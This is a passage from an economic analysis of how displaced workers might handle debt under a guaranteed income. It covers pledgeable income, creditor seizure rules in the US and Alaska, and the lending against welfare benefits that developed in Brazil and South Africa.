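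Mortgage borrowers mostly recovered. Boctor (2024) studied 500,000 credit reports, using differences in how readily mortgage companies granted payment pauses. The pauses reduced delinquency by up to 5 percentage points and foreclosure by 1 percentage point, and these effects lasted three years. Derby reports that the flow into serious delinquency was still low by historical standards in late 2026, even after early-stage mortgage delinquencies had risen.

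The federal government automatically paused student loan payments for more than three years, whether or not the borrower had lost income, and then did not report late payments to credit bureaus for another year. When missed payments reappeared on credit reports in early 2025, the share of all household debt that was delinquent rose from 3.6% to 4.3% in one quarter, Fortune (2025) reported. A federal student loan goes into default after about 270 days of missed payments, so defaults did not return to credit reports until the end of that year. About 1 million borrowers defaulted in a single quarter at that point, according to Quartz (2026).

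Jacob, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* that the average new defaulter was nearly 40 and had not been behind on student loans before the pandemic. They think it is too early to fear that repayment problems will spread to other kinds of credit. Some of these borrowers may have committed the spare money to other bills during the payment pause, or lost the habit of paying, but the data don't show which.

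The mortgage pauses ended when jobs were plentiful and house prices had risen, so most borrowers could resume paying, and many of the rest could sell their homes. After permanent displacement, borrowers might be unable to do either. A pause would then mainly delay default and leave a larger debt, as it would for household A on 40% of its old pay.

### Flat payments and payments tied to old wages

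Pandemic benefits showed that payments close to the old wage can keep people up to date on their debts. Most guaranteed-income proposals would pay a much smaller, flat amount. If both example households lost all their wages, Household A would still have $3,828 a month of housing costs and debt payments, and could cut its other spending to $2,000. Household B, the single renter, would need $2,200 a month for essentials and debt payments, of which only $450 is for debt. These figures ignore tax.

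| | Household A (two adults) | Household B (one adult) |
|---|---|---|
| Old monthly wages | $12,500 | $3,000 |
| Bare monthly budget, including debts | $5,828 | $2,200 |
| With a flat $1,000 per adult | $3,828 short | $1,200 short |
| With half of old wages | $422 to spare | $700 short |
| Flat payment per adult that would be enough | $2,914 | $2,200 |
| Share of old wages that would be enough | 47% | 73% |

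Household B would still put rent and food ahead of its debts, so its lenders may get nothing from the flat payment. Household A's two payments together cover only groceries and other daily costs.

Linking the benefit to old wages keeps A from defaulting but not B, which suits mortgage lenders but would be hard to defend as social policy. Replacing half of old wages also costs much more, at $7,750 a month for the two households compared with $3,000 for the flat payment. The total amount matters at least as much as how it is divided. If the $7,750 were split equally among the three adults, each would get $2,583, leaving B with $383 to spare and A $661 short.

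Real unemployment insurance falls between the two because states tie benefits to wages but cap them. In 2011, Mississippi paid at most about $6,000 over 26 weeks, or roughly $1,000 a month. For a well-paid worker there, the benefit was in practice a flat payment of the size in this example.

#### What would make household A solvent

A larger payment could be combined with a write-down of the mortgage. The couple need $2,000 for daily costs and $1,300 for property tax, insurance and other debts, so only income above $3,300 a month can go towards the mortgage. At 6.5% over 30 years, each $1 a month repays about $158 of debt. If G is the couple's monthly guaranteed income, the largest mortgage they can afford is

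158 × (G − 3,300).

| Couple's monthly payment | Mortgage they can afford | Write-down needed |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | None | All $400,000, and they are still $1,300 short |
| $4,000 | $111,000 | $289,000 |
| $5,000 | $269,000 | $131,000 |
| $5,828 | $400,000 | None |

With $1,000 per adult, no mortgage write-down is enough. Even if the lender cancelled the whole mortgage, the household could not afford to run the home and pay its other bills. It would have to sell and find somewhere to live for very little. For households like this, the second premise fails unless the guaranteed income is several times larger than the amounts in the American trials.

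### Softening the transition

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one. If both partners in A found jobs at 40% of their old pay, their combined wages would fall by $90,000 a year, and they would be $1,528 a month short even after cutting back. Insurance covering half of the lost wages would pay them $3,750 a month before tax, which should cover the shortfall.

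A small US wage insurance programme for older workers who lost jobs to foreign trade paid each person at most $10,000 over two years. The maximum would give the couple $833 a month between them, leaving them about $700 short. Because wage insurance tops up pay from a new job, it would help people whom AI pushes into lower-paid work but not those who can't find work.

A phased benefit could start near the old wage and fall gradually to the level of a guaranteed income. Suppose A's benefit began at half of old wages, $6,250 a month, and fell evenly to $2,000 over two years. The couple's income would fall short of their bills from the fourth month, but their $42,000 of savings would last about two years. With only $2,000 a month from the start, the savings would run out in 11 months. The phased benefit gives the couple another year to sell the home, retrain or negotiate with the lender, although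 the mortgage remains unaffordable. The extra year is valuable if house prices hold up, but much less so if thousands of neighbours are selling too.

The government could also pay out the same total faster, with a high benefit for a year and then a sudden drop. The couple's savings would run out at about the same time, but only if they saved the excess from the first year. Flamang and Kancherla suggest that smoother payments may do more to keep borrowers up to date on their loans, because delinquency became sensitive to unemployment again soon after the pandemic supplements ended.

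A cheaper approach is to help only unemployed people who have mortgages. The NBER's *Higher Unemployment Insurance Boosts Consumer Credit* points out that roughly half of the people who receive unemployment benefits have one, so raising benefits for everyone is a poorly targeted way to prevent foreclosure. After 2008, the federal Hardest Hit Fund paid for more targeted help. Such a programme would have to pay A the whole $3,828 a month on top of the flat payment, for as long as the couple kept the home. B, who rents, would get nothing, and most of A's share would go to the mortgage lender.

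## How much can be borrowed against a guaranteed income

Lenders need an applicant's income to keep arriving, and they want a way to collect it if the borrower stops paying. Future income that meets both conditions is called pledgeable income. A new government payment of $1,000 a month raises the recipient's pledgeable income by less than $1,000 a month if a later government might abolish the payment, and may not raise it at all if the law bars creditors from taking the money.

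### The largest debt a payment can support

Suppose a person receives a permanent payment of b dollars a year and can borrow at interest rate r. A debt of D dollars costs r × D in interest each year. The person can stop the debt from growing only if b is at least r × D, so the most they can owe is

D = b / r.

A payment of $12,000 a year can support at most $240,000 of debt at 5% interest. At that limit, the borrower spends the whole payment on interest and never reduces the debt. If the borrower had to repay the loan within 30 years, the same payment would support about $186,000.

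These figures treat the payment as certain. Suppose instead that there is a constant yearly chance λ that the government abolishes it, after which the lender gets nothing. The chance that the payment still exists after t years is e^(−λt), and a dollar that arrives in t years is worth e^(−rt) today. Adding up all the future payments gives

∫₀^∞ b × e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) dt = b / (r + λ).

If λ, the risk of abolition, is 10%, the limit falls from $240,000 to $80,000. The lender in effect charges 15% interest, 5% for the money and 10% for the risk, so the $12,000 payment covers the interest on only $80,000. Even a 1% risk lowers the limit by $40,000. If the 10% risk were instead that the government would halve the payment, and could do so repeatedly, the limit would be $120,000.

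Nobody can measure λ for a programme that doesn't exist yet. Lenders would probably assume a low value for a payment that most voters had received for decades, and a high one for a new payment passed by a narrow majority. Abolition would affect every recipient at once, so a lender couldn't reduce the risk by lending to more of them.

No borrower could hand over the whole payment, because they would have nothing to live on. Household B, the single renter, needs $21,000 a year for essentials ($1,750 a month), so a $12,000 payment by itself would leave nothing for lenders. Suppose someone with cheaper housing lives on $11,000 a year, and the law lets creditors take a quarter of the payment.

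| Part of the payment | Yearly amount | Debt it supports with no risk of abolition | Debt it supports with a 10% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $12,000 | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| The quarter that creditors can take | $3,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| What is left after living costs | $1,000 | $20,000 | $6,700 |

If there is a 10% risk that the guaranteed income will be abolished, lenders could enforce a debt of $20,000 against someone who can afford only $6,700. Some of what they collected would come out of the borrower's money for food and rent. A cautious lender would lend no more than $6,700.

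Lenders make some loans they could never enforce, because most borrowers pay willingly to protect their credit records or keep their cars. The $20,000 therefore limits only what lenders could recover from someone who had stopped paying, and total lending could be higher.

### What creditors can seize

According to the Department of Labor, federal law limits wage garnishment to 25% of disposable earnings (roughly take-home pay) or the amount above 30 times the federal minimum hourly wage each week, whichever is less. At $7.25 an hour, the law protects the first $217.50 a week. Household B takes home about $580 a week, so a creditor could collect $145 a week, or about $7,500 a year. Some states protect more of a worker's pay.

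A payment of $12,000 a year is $231 a week, $13 above the protected amount, so under the wage rules creditors could take only $690 a year. But those federal limits probably wouldn't cover a guaranteed income, because it isn't pay for work. They apply to earnings from personal services, which the Department of Labor takes to include pensions. Unless Congress or a state protected the payment separately, creditors might be able to seize all of it once it reached a bank account.

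Social Security, the federal system of retirement and disability benefits, has much stronger protection. Section 207 of the Social Security Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Assignment*, prevents creditors from seizing benefits and recipients from signing over future benefits to a lender, so the benefits can't serve as collateral. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 79-4* lists exceptions for unpaid federal taxes, child support and alimony.

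The federal government can also take Social Security benefits to recover defaulted student loans, but it must leave the borrower $750 a month, an amount it set in 1996. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Department of Education Suspending Plan to Seize Tax Refunds and Wages* that $750 is now less than 60% of the poverty line.

A creditor with a legal right to collect may not be able to use it. The government largely stopped seizing income for student loans in 2020. It announced in 2025 that it would start again, as CBS News reported, but the Department of Education later postponed the plan. Private lenders could face similar pressure if a large share of voters lived on a payment that creditors were seizing.

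Alaska pays almost every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. The Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 43.23.140. Exemption of and levy on permanent fund dividends* (2024) protects only 20% of the dividend from ordinary creditors. Even that 20% is open to some claims, including child support, court fines, defaulted education loans and court judgments for unpaid rent.

Alaska used to protect more of its Permanent Fund dividend from creditors. The legislature exempted half of the dividend in 1985, in *An Act Limiting the exemption of permanent fund dividends*, and 45% in 1992. It cut the exemption to 20% in 1998, in *An Act Relating to the exemption from levy, execution, garnishment, attachment*.

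The state limits how far ahead creditors can claim dividends. It doesn't accept a seizure or assignment of a dividend before 1 April of the year it pays that dividend. A creditor with a court judgment can file a new claim each year, but a resident can't sign away the next ten dividends to get a loan today.

The next table applies each set of rules to a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year, assuming a 5% interest rate and a 10% chance each year that the income is abolished. It leaves out Alaska's restriction on timing and the special claims of governments and families.

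| Rules applied to the payment | Creditors could take each year | Enforceable debt |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | $0 | $0 |
| Wage garnishment | $690 | $4,600 |
| Alaska's dividend | $9,600 | $64,000 |

American law has precedents for almost any answer to how much people could borrow against a guaranteed income. The amount of unsecured credit the income could support would depend largely on the law that created it.

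### How lenders must count benefit income

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders can't discount an applicant's income merely because it comes from public assistance. The act's rules count Social Security and unemployment benefits as public assistance, so they would probably count a guaranteed income too.

Lenders can still consider how long an applicant is likely to remain eligible for the income and "whether the creditor can attach or garnish the income", according to *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator that writes these rules. A lender could therefore give less weight to a guaranteed income that the law protected from seizure by creditors.

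The same rules require lenders to judge public-assistance income by the applicant's own circumstances, not by group statistics. This requirement is hard to apply to a universal payment, because the risk of abolition is the same for everybody. It is unclear whether a lender could apply the same discount for political risk to all recipients.

The CFPB weakened a related protection in April 2026. The bureau now holds, in *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, which occurs when a policy treats everyone alike on paper but disproportionately excludes a protected group without a good business reason. A lender that automatically ignored public-assistance income would still be breaking the rules. But a lender that required five years with the same employer would exclude most people who live on benefits, and they would now find that policy harder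 to challenge.

Two organisations sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the change, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC, which published that account, is representing them.

Mortgage lenders must check a borrower's ability to repay, but the rule doesn't require the borrower to have a job. The first of the eight factors the CFPB (2013) told lenders to consider is "current or reasonably expected income or assets". Employment status is another, but it matters mainly when the lender is relying on a wage.

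#### How long the income must last

Under Fannie Mae's *B3-3.1-01, General Income Information* (2026), the version in force since March 2026, a lender can generally assume that income with no end date will continue if the applicant has a record of receiving it and nothing suggests otherwise. Income with an end date must last at least three years from the date of the loan. Unless they have reason for doubt, lenders don't have to verify that Social Security retirement benefits based on the borrower's own work will continue, according to Fannie Mae's *B3-3.4-15, Social Security Income* (2026).

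Payments in OpenResearch's trial lasted exactly three years, so they would have failed this test for anyone who applied after they began. A permanent guaranteed income would probably count in full, as if λ were zero.

The three-year cut-off makes little sense by the arithmetic above. An income of $1,000 a month that lasts just over three years could count as much towards a thirty-year mortgage as $1,000 a month for life, even though the lifetime income is worth about seven times as much. Lenders also assume that open-ended income will continue, but they might stop counting a guaranteed income within weeks if Congress seriously considered a bill to abolish it, even if the bill later failed.

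Fannie Mae also lets lenders add 25% to untaxed income, to make it comparable with wages before tax. If a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month were tax-free, it would count as $1,250. At a debt-to-income ratio of 50%, the highest that Fannie Mae has accepted, the recipient could owe up to $625 a month. If property tax and insurance were $200, the remaining $425 would support a mortgage of about $67,000 at 6.5% over 30 years.

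That borrower would have $375 a month left for food, heating and everything else. If many borrowers lived on small guaranteed incomes, lenders would do better to check how many dollars remain after debt payments.

### Retired borrowers

Retirees are the closest existing example of borrowers with a secure income and no wages. Private creditors can't seize their Social Security, yet many retirees have mortgages and credit cards. Lenders are evidently willing to lend on the basis of a home or a good payment record, even when they can't seize the borrower's main income.

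Age seems to make borrowing harder. *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* (Amornsiripanitch, 2023) used data on millions of American mortgage applications to compare people who were similar in many other respects. Older applicants were more likely to be refused refinancing, and older borrowers paid higher interest rates and fees. According to figures in National Mortgage News' *Older borrowers face higher barriers to homeownership, Fed says*, the gap in rejections was more than twice as large for applicants aged 70 or over as for those in their fifties.

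Lenders appear to reject older applicants partly because those applicants are more likely to die before repaying. The later journal version of *The Age Gap in Mortgage Access* found evidence for this using the COVID-19 pandemic. In the borrowing formula, death has the same effect as abolition, because both end a personal payment. Someone in their mid-seventies has roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year. Adding that to a 5% interest rate lowers the limit on a $12,000 payment from $240,000 to $150,000, even with no political risk. The true limit would be lower, because the risk of death rises every year.

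Survey data suggest that older borrowers pay higher interest rates partly because they don't shop around enough, which is unrelated to how secure their income is.

The rise in rejections with age is only weak evidence about borrowers without wages, because it also appears among younger applicants, most of whom have jobs, and the application data don't show whether income comes from a wage or a pension. Retirees also differ from displaced workers in ways that matter to lenders. Many own their homes outright, and Medicare pays for much of their health care. A displaced 40-year-old with the same monthly income would be much less likely to die during the loan, but would probably have less collateral.

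A lender can't reject someone simply for being 60, but the CFPB allows it to consider the applicant's occupation and time to retirement when judging whether their income will last until the loan is repaid. A lender could presumably apply the same reasoning to a 35-year-old whose occupation seemed likely to disappear because of AI.

### Lending against assets instead of income

Some borrowers can use their savings to qualify for a mortgage. Under Fannie Mae's *B3-3.4-06, Employment Related Assets as Qualifying Income* (2026), the lender divides the borrower's eligible assets, after certain deductions, by the number of months in the loan and counts the result as monthly income. A borrower with $360,000 of eligible retirement savings after deductions would have $1,000 a month of income for a 30-year mortgage.

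Under Fannie Mae's method, $360,000 of savings counts the same as a guaranteed income of $1,000 a month, which the borrowing formula values at $240,000 or less. The savings figure is higher because the method gives no credit for investment returns. This is cautious, but savings have the advantage that they don't depend on a vote in Congress.

Few displaced workers could use this route. Household A's $42,000 would add only $117 a month, and ordinary bank savings generally don't qualify unless they came from a source such as a severance package. Fannie Mae also excludes inheritances, lottery winnings and proceeds from property sales, though borrowers may be able to count interest and dividends under other rules. If investment returns replaced wages as the main private income, rules that favour savings from a job would work poorly even for wealthy borrowers, though they would probably have little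 trouble finding another lender.

### Whether creditors should be able to take the payment

If a guaranteed income is fully protected from creditors, recipients can always buy food but have little to offer an unsecured lender. If creditors can seize it, recipients can borrow more cheaply, but some of those who default will have too little to live on.

#### The case for letting creditors in

Pauley (1998), an aide to a state senator, argued for letting creditors take more of Alaska's dividend, 45% of which was still protected at the time. Pauley called the exemption a "hidden tax" on responsible consumers, because they had to cover the losses from people who defaulted and kept their dividends.

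The break-even formula for interest rates partly supports this argument. Suppose 100 people each borrow $2,000 for a year, 20 of them default, and the lender's funding cost is 5%. If the lender loses 80% of what each defaulter owes, it must charge 25% interest to break even. If it could seize enough of their guaranteed income to cut its losses to 40%, it could break even at 14.1%.

| | Payment protected | Payment seizable |
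|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 25% | 14.1% |
| Each of the 80 who repay pays | $2,500 | $2,283 |
| Each of the 20 who default pays | $500 | $1,370 |

Seizure saves each borrower who repays $217 and takes $870 from each one who defaults. Both totals come to about $17,400, so with the same borrowers and the same number of defaults, seizure moves money from defaulters to everyone else. Pauley is right that protection costs reliable borrowers something, but it also works as insurance, because most people who default have suffered a misfortune. Borrowers pay $217 more if they repay, and in return they keep $870 if they default. That insurance looks worth having for someone living on $12,000 a year, since $870 is most of a month's income.

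A better argument for seizure is that some people could not borrow without it, since lenders often refuse risky applicants instead of charging them more. Someone without a wage or property may have only the guaranteed income to offer. If they need $2,000 to repair a car or move to a town with more work, a law that stops them from pledging any of that income could leave them worse off. Seizure might also reduce defaults, since borrowers would gain less by refusing to pay.

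The size of these benefits is uncertain because no study appears to have measured whether Alaskan lenders lent more or charged less after the state exposed more of the dividend to creditors in 1998.

#### The case for full protection

Taxpayers would fund a guaranteed income so that everybody could afford the basics. If creditors took $3,000 of a $12,000 payment, the government would have to replace the money or leave the recipient without enough for the basics. If it replaced the money, taxpayers would in effect be guaranteeing private loans, and lenders would have less reason to check whether borrowers could repay them.

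Lenders would still make some loans if the guaranteed income were fully protected from creditors, as they do to retirees. Mortgage and car lenders would still have collateral, and card companies could expect most customers to repay to keep their cards. Full protection would mainly reduce lending to young renters with no assets and no record of repaying debts.

#### Partial protection

A legislature could protect enough of a guaranteed income to cover living costs and let creditors take the rest. Alaska instead lets creditors take up to 80% of its Permanent Fund dividend, whether or not the recipient has other income. That may be tolerable for a small yearly supplement, but it would be dangerous for a payment that people lived on.

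A fixed floor avoids this problem. If the law protected the first $11,000 a year, creditors could reach $1,000 of a $12,000 payment and $13,000 of a $24,000 payment. But the floor would have to rise with prices. The government protects $217.50 a week of wages from student loan collection. That amount dates from 2009, and NCLC estimates that it has since lost more than 30% of its buying power.

The law could also limit how many years of payments people can pledge. If creditors could take a quarter of a $12,000 annual payment for at most three years, and the program had a 10% yearly risk of abolition, the enforceable debt would be about $7,200, compared with $20,000 without the time limit. That would cover a car repair or a move while preventing a 25-year-old from pledging decades of income.

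A rising floor combined with a short time limit seems the best compromise, because it would allow small loans while protecting most of the payment from creditors. With a guaranteed income of $12,000 a year, the choice of limits would make little difference to most people, because few could safely pledge more than a small part of the payment. It would matter much more if the income were well above living costs, or if lenders could collect instalments before the recipient received the money, as some already do with welfare benefits in other countries.

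## Loans repaid directly out of welfare benefits

With a benefit-secured loan, the government, or the bank that handles the borrower's welfare payment, takes each instalment out of the payment, sends it to the lender and gives the borrower what is left. Brazil and South Africa have had such lending on a large scale, mostly to people with little or no wage income. Their experience is probably the best evidence on how lenders would treat people living on a guaranteed income.

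Deducting instalments from a benefit before it is paid out removes most of the risk of non-payment, because the borrower cannot skip an instalment. The lender can still lose money if the benefit stops or the borrower dies.

Deducting loan payments from benefits doesn't prevent the misfortunes that make people miss payments, and it removes the informal insurance that skipping payments provides. Suppose a woman receives $1,000 a month, spends $850 on essentials and owes $150 a month on a loan. Her car then needs a $300 repair. With an ordinary loan, she could skip two instalments, though she would face late fees and a worse credit record. With a benefit-secured loan, only $850 reaches her, so she has to take the $300 from her rent or food money. The lender's records also hide her trouble, because every instalment is paid on time.

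### Brazil's loans against Auxílio Brasil

Auxílio Brasil, which replaced Bolsa Família in 2021 and 2022, was Brazil's main cash transfer to poor families and reached more than 20 million households. In August 2022, two months before a presidential election, Law 14.431 allowed recipients to commit up to 40% of the benefit to loan instalments. The terms, quoted in *Nota Técnica sobre a ADI 7.223/DF* by IEPREV, a Brazilian institute for social security law, did not let borrowers revoke the deduction and made them alone liable for the debt.

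The permanent benefit was R$400 a month, about $77, though the government had temporarily raised it to R$600. Forty per cent of R$400 is R$160, which became the largest monthly instalment. According to The Brazilian Report, borrowers could repay over as many as 24 months, at up to 3.5% a month, or 51% a year. The instalment A on a loan of D, at monthly interest rate i over n months, is

A = D × i / (1 − (1 + i)^(−n)).

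A loan of R$2,000 on these terms cost R$124.55 a month, or R$2,989 in total. The largest possible loan was about R$2,570, for which the borrower repaid R$3,840.

Caixa, a state-owned bank, lent R$1.8 billion in the first three days (Correio Braziliense, *Consignado pode ser barrado pelo TCU*, 2022). The bank's president said on 17 October that this money had gone to 700,000 people (Correio Braziliense, 2022). That is about R$2,570 each, almost exactly the maximum. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that most borrowers took about as much as the rules allowed. People borrowing for something specific, such as a new fridge, would have asked for a wider range of amounts. More than 3.5 million people eventually borrowed, or about one for every six households in the programme.

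#### The election and the audit court

Caixa began lending between the two rounds of the election in which President Jair Bolsonaro was seeking a second term. The government had estimated that wider use of deduction loans, including those to pensioners, would put R$77 billion into circulation before the vote, Brasil de Fato reported. Lucas Furtado, a prosecutor attached to the federal audit court, asked the court to stop Caixa's lending, arguing that its purpose was purely electoral. Congresso em Foco's *TCU sugere suspensão do consignado do Auxílio Brasil* reports that the court's staff recommended suspension on 20 October because the loans could interfere with the election.

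Aroldo Cedraz, the court minister in charge of the case, held that the court could judge only whether Caixa had skipped its own procedures or risk checks, and he sent the electoral question to the electoral court, J1 Diário reported. He later dismissed the case because Caixa's answers about its procedures and risk checks satisfied him, according to Tudo em Dia. The dismissal did not address whether the loans were good for borrowers.

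The government that took office in January 2023 restricted the loans by ministerial ordinance, cutting the share of the benefit that could be deducted from 40% to 5%, the maximum interest rate to 2.5% a month and the longest term to six months. On a R$400 benefit, the largest possible loan fell from about R$2,570 to R$110. According to BC Notícias, the main worry about the original scheme was that instalments would use up money the programme provides for food.

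#### When the benefit stopped

Recipients still owed the debt if they left the programme. A family that left after paying six instalments on a R$2,000 loan at 3.5% a month would still owe about R$1,640, with no benefit to pay it from.

Itabira Online reported that the new government reviewed the register and blocked payments to 8.4 million families between March and December 2023. That is equivalent to about two fifths of the households in the programme when the lending began, though some presumably got the benefit back after correcting their records. It also reported that a federal audit had already found that 468,000 families with incomes outside the limits received Auxílio Brasil in 2022. If any of them borrowed, their lenders were relying on payments that the government had good reason to stop.

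No lender or public body seems to have published figures on the losses that followed. A rough calculation gives an idea of how large they would have had to be. Brazilian banks could borrow from each other at 13.66% a year in October 2022, or about 1.07% a month. Suppose a constant share h of borrowers stops paying for good each month and the lender recovers nothing from them. Ignoring running costs, a lender charging 3.5% a month breaks even when

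(1 − h) × 1.035 = 1.0107,

so h is about 2.3% a month, or a quarter of borrowers a year. In a quiet year, with few people leaving the programme, the loans would have been very profitable. But 2023 was not a quiet year. If borrowers lost the benefit as often as other recipients and few of them regained it, lenders could have lost money even at 51% a year.

The high price may therefore have been partly a charge for political risk, the λ of the borrowing formula. Families paid that price and still owed the debt if the government removed them from the programme. The law made borrowers solely liable, but taxpayers were still exposed to losses because the state owned the main lender. Salomão reported that in 2023 Wellington Dias, the minister responsible for Bolsa Família, had no settled plan for recipients who were struggling to repay. One option was to let them into a government programme for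 renegotiating debts.

#### What the courts decided

A political party, the PDT, asked Brazil's Supreme Court to strike down the law. In October 2022 Justice Nunes Marques refused to suspend it while the case continued, according to Expresso Carioca's *Ministro mantém liberação de consignados a beneficiários de programas*. The prosecutor general's office, however, concluded in *Parecer AJCONST/PGR Nº 813126/2022* (Ministério Público Federal, 2022) that the law violated the principles of human dignity and consumer protection.

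The full court upheld the law in September 2023. According to IEPREV's summary of the leading opinion, Nunes Marques reasoned that poverty does not take away people's ability to plan for themselves, and that their dignity includes responsibility for their own choices. He also relied on rules that banned active marketing to recipients and required loan forms in everyday language.

That is a serious argument, since a law that stops poor people from borrowing treats them as less competent than everyone else. But the argument is strongest when people can choose among several offers, and Caixa made most of these loans. The choice was also irrevocable, so a family that signed in October could not back out in January, when it might have known much more about what it could afford.

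A later ruling gave more weight to hardship. Brazilian law lets people renegotiate their debts if they can't repay them while keeping a minimum income, which a decree set at R$600 a month. The decree excluded deduction loans from the calculation of what a debtor had left, but the Supreme Court struck down that exclusion in April 2026, according to Vilbert (2026) in *Informativo Estratégico STF 1214*.

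Suppose a pensioner receives R$1,500 a month, has R$500 deducted for a loan and owes another R$500 a month on other consumer debts. She has R$500 left, which is below the R$600 minimum. Under the old rule she officially had R$1,000, so she didn't qualify for help. The court kept the minimum at R$600 for now but ordered yearly studies of whether it should change.

### South Africa's grants

South Africa comes closer than most countries to an economy in which more people live on transfers than on wages. *Social Grants* (James, Neves and Torkelson, 2020), a report for the human rights organisation Black Sash, reports that 18 million people received grants and 10 million had wage income. The grants went to children, older people and people with disabilities. Most unemployed adults got no grant of their own, so many lived on a relative's.

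In 2012 the social security agency hired Cash Paymaster Services to pay the grants. The company took recipients' fingerprints and opened nearly 10.5 million bank accounts for them. From 2013, other businesses owned by its parent, Net1, sold grant recipients loans, insurance, mobile phone credit and electricity. Net1 knew when each customer's money would arrive, and its system deducted what they owed before they could withdraw any cash. Other lenders soon used the same system to collect instalments automatically.

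A 2004 law already barred people from transferring or pledging social grants, but it had little effect on lenders who collected from recipients' bank accounts as soon as the grants arrived. In 2016, government regulations banned deductions from children's and temporary grants and allowed only one deduction from adults' permanent grants, for a funeral policy costing up to 10% of the grant. Net1 and other lenders went to court, arguing that recipients should be free to use their accounts as they liked and that the minister had no authority over the financial sector. In 2018, the Supreme Court of Appeal called for clear, enforceable measures to protect the grants.

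The Post Office took over most payments that year, using a new account that does not allow automatic debits. By March 2019, 71% of recipients had this account, while 9.5% still used Net1's and 19.5% banked elsewhere. Convenience was one reason to stay with Net1. The number of places paying out grants fell from 10,000 to 1,740 when the provider changed. In one rural area, Net1 paid customers at the community hall, while the nearest post office was at least 40 kilometres away.

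#### Fieldwork and prevalence

James and colleagues interviewed five to ten people in each of nine places. They chose only grant recipients who were already in debt, so the interviews can't show what share of all recipients borrowed or how many got into trouble. The report gives figures of about one million and about three million people for two kinds of lending. These match the shares of recipients whose accounts allowed automatic debits, so they are better read as the number who could have borrowed in these ways.

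One interviewee, a pensioner named Rose Majoro, lived with eight relatives on just under R4,000 a month in grants (about $275 in 2019) and sometimes borrowed R1,000 from Net1 to feed and clothe them. Another, an unemployed woman of 31 named Lindiwe, lived in a household of five with two child grants worth R840 a month. She found Net1's instalments too high and switched to the Post Office account, but was still short of money and began borrowing from a local lender at 30% interest. None of the interviewees repaid a loan from business profits.

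Torkelson's *Predatory Welfare* (Polity, 2026), which draws on seven years of fieldwork, opens with a more extreme case. According to the publisher's description, a mother went to collect her daughter's R350 child grant in October 2016 and found 26 cents in the account. Nearly all the money had gone on phone credit, electricity, a funeral policy, a loan instalment and bank fees. The case shows that the system could empty an account within moments of a payment, but not how often this happened.

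### Welfare as collateral

The Brazilian economist Lena Lavinas argues that cash transfers now serve as collateral, so lenders can sell credit to people they once ignored. James and Torkelson reach a similar view about South Africa. A regular state payment gives a poor person something to borrow against, the payment system lets lenders collect, and part of the money meant for food goes to interest. On this view, the state should not treat borrowing as a substitute for adequate benefits and public services. Elizabeth Ngoepe, another pensioner in the interviews, borrowed to pay her son's university fees because his state bursary had not arrived.

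The harm from these loans depends on what people would have done without them. Poor South Africans were already borrowing from informal moneylenders before 2012, and some of those lenders kept customers' bank cards as security. James and colleagues report that such lenders charged interest of 30% to 80% a month, compared with about 5% a month plus fees from Net1, and that many of the people they met considered Net1 the least bad choice. Loans repaid by deduction could save a good deal of money for people who, like Lindiwe, were going to borrow anyway, but were more likely to harm those who borrowed only because a salesperson was standing beside the pay point. The interviews include both kinds of borrower but don't show which was more common.

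### Why such safe loans cost so much

According to James and colleagues, deducting repayments directly from benefits reduced defaults on Net1's loans to practically zero. They infer this from how the system worked, not from the lender's accounts, but it is plausible. They also calculate that, despite the low defaults, Net1's fees amounted to interest of 54% to 112% a year.

Rose Majoro borrowed R1,000 and repaid R220 a month for six months, or R1,320 in total. Because the debt shrank each month, the R320 charge works out at about 8.6% a month. If the lender's own money cost 8% a year, funding her loan would have cost about R23. If one borrower in twenty had repaid nothing, covering that loss would have added R54 to the charge for each loan. Under these assumptions, that would have left more than R240 for running costs and profit.

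Running costs account for part of the price of small loans, because setting up a R1,000 loan takes about as much work as setting up an R8,000 one. South African rules therefore allowed lenders to charge R150 to start a R1,000 loan and R50 a month afterwards, plus interest of 5% a month. Over six months, a lender could legally charge R750 on a R1,000 loan, or 75% of the amount borrowed, compared with 44% on R8,000.

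Those limits were meant for short-term unsecured loans, which usually carry a high risk of default. Loans against grants fell into the same category, so lenders could charge for that risk even though they hardly faced it, because they could collect repayment before the borrower received the grant.

Net1 faced little of the competition that might have brought prices down. Most large banks would not lend to people with incomes below about R3,500 a month, and Net1 had information about recipients that its rivals lacked. Its customers' main alternative was a moneylender charging at least 30% a month, so Net1 could charge far more than its costs and still offer the best deal available.

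### Deduction from wages and pensions

Deducting loan repayments from income has a longer and more respectable history among people with secure incomes. Brazil has allowed it for public employees and retired people since 1991, and extended it to private employees in 2003. *Consumption Smoothing or Consumption Binging* (Garber, Mian and colleagues, 2021) cites research that found personal credit then grew a great deal. From 2007 to 2016, these payroll loans made up about 18% of Brazilian household debt.

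Someone with expensive debts can save a great deal. The typical payroll loan in 2014 cost about 23% a year, compared with the 498% that Brunelli and colleagues reported for overdue card debt a few years later. A worker who owed R$1,000 for a year would owe R$1,230 at the first rate and R$5,980 at the second. Lenders can charge the lower rate because deduction greatly reduces their losses from default.

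#### What borrowers did with the credit

Garber and colleagues studied the Brazilian government's push to expand this kind of lending. From 2011 the government put new capital into its two largest banks, which advertised heavily and sold payroll loans mainly to public employees. The researchers followed 763,423 borrowers and compared public with private employees of similar age, pay, education, occupation and location. The two groups' debts had moved together before 2011. By 2014, public employees' debts had grown by an extra 15% of their 2010 income, or almost two months' pay.

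These loans cost about 20% a year after inflation, so someone who borrowed R$1,000 and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments would give up about R$1,670 of future spending. Borrowing at that rate makes sense for people who expect to earn much more later, but the borrowers' wages typically grew by about 1% a year. Workers in occupations where pay rises quickly with age did not borrow more than others, while those with less education and less financial knowledge in their jobs did. The least financially sophisticated fifth increased their debt by about 5% of income more than other borrowers.

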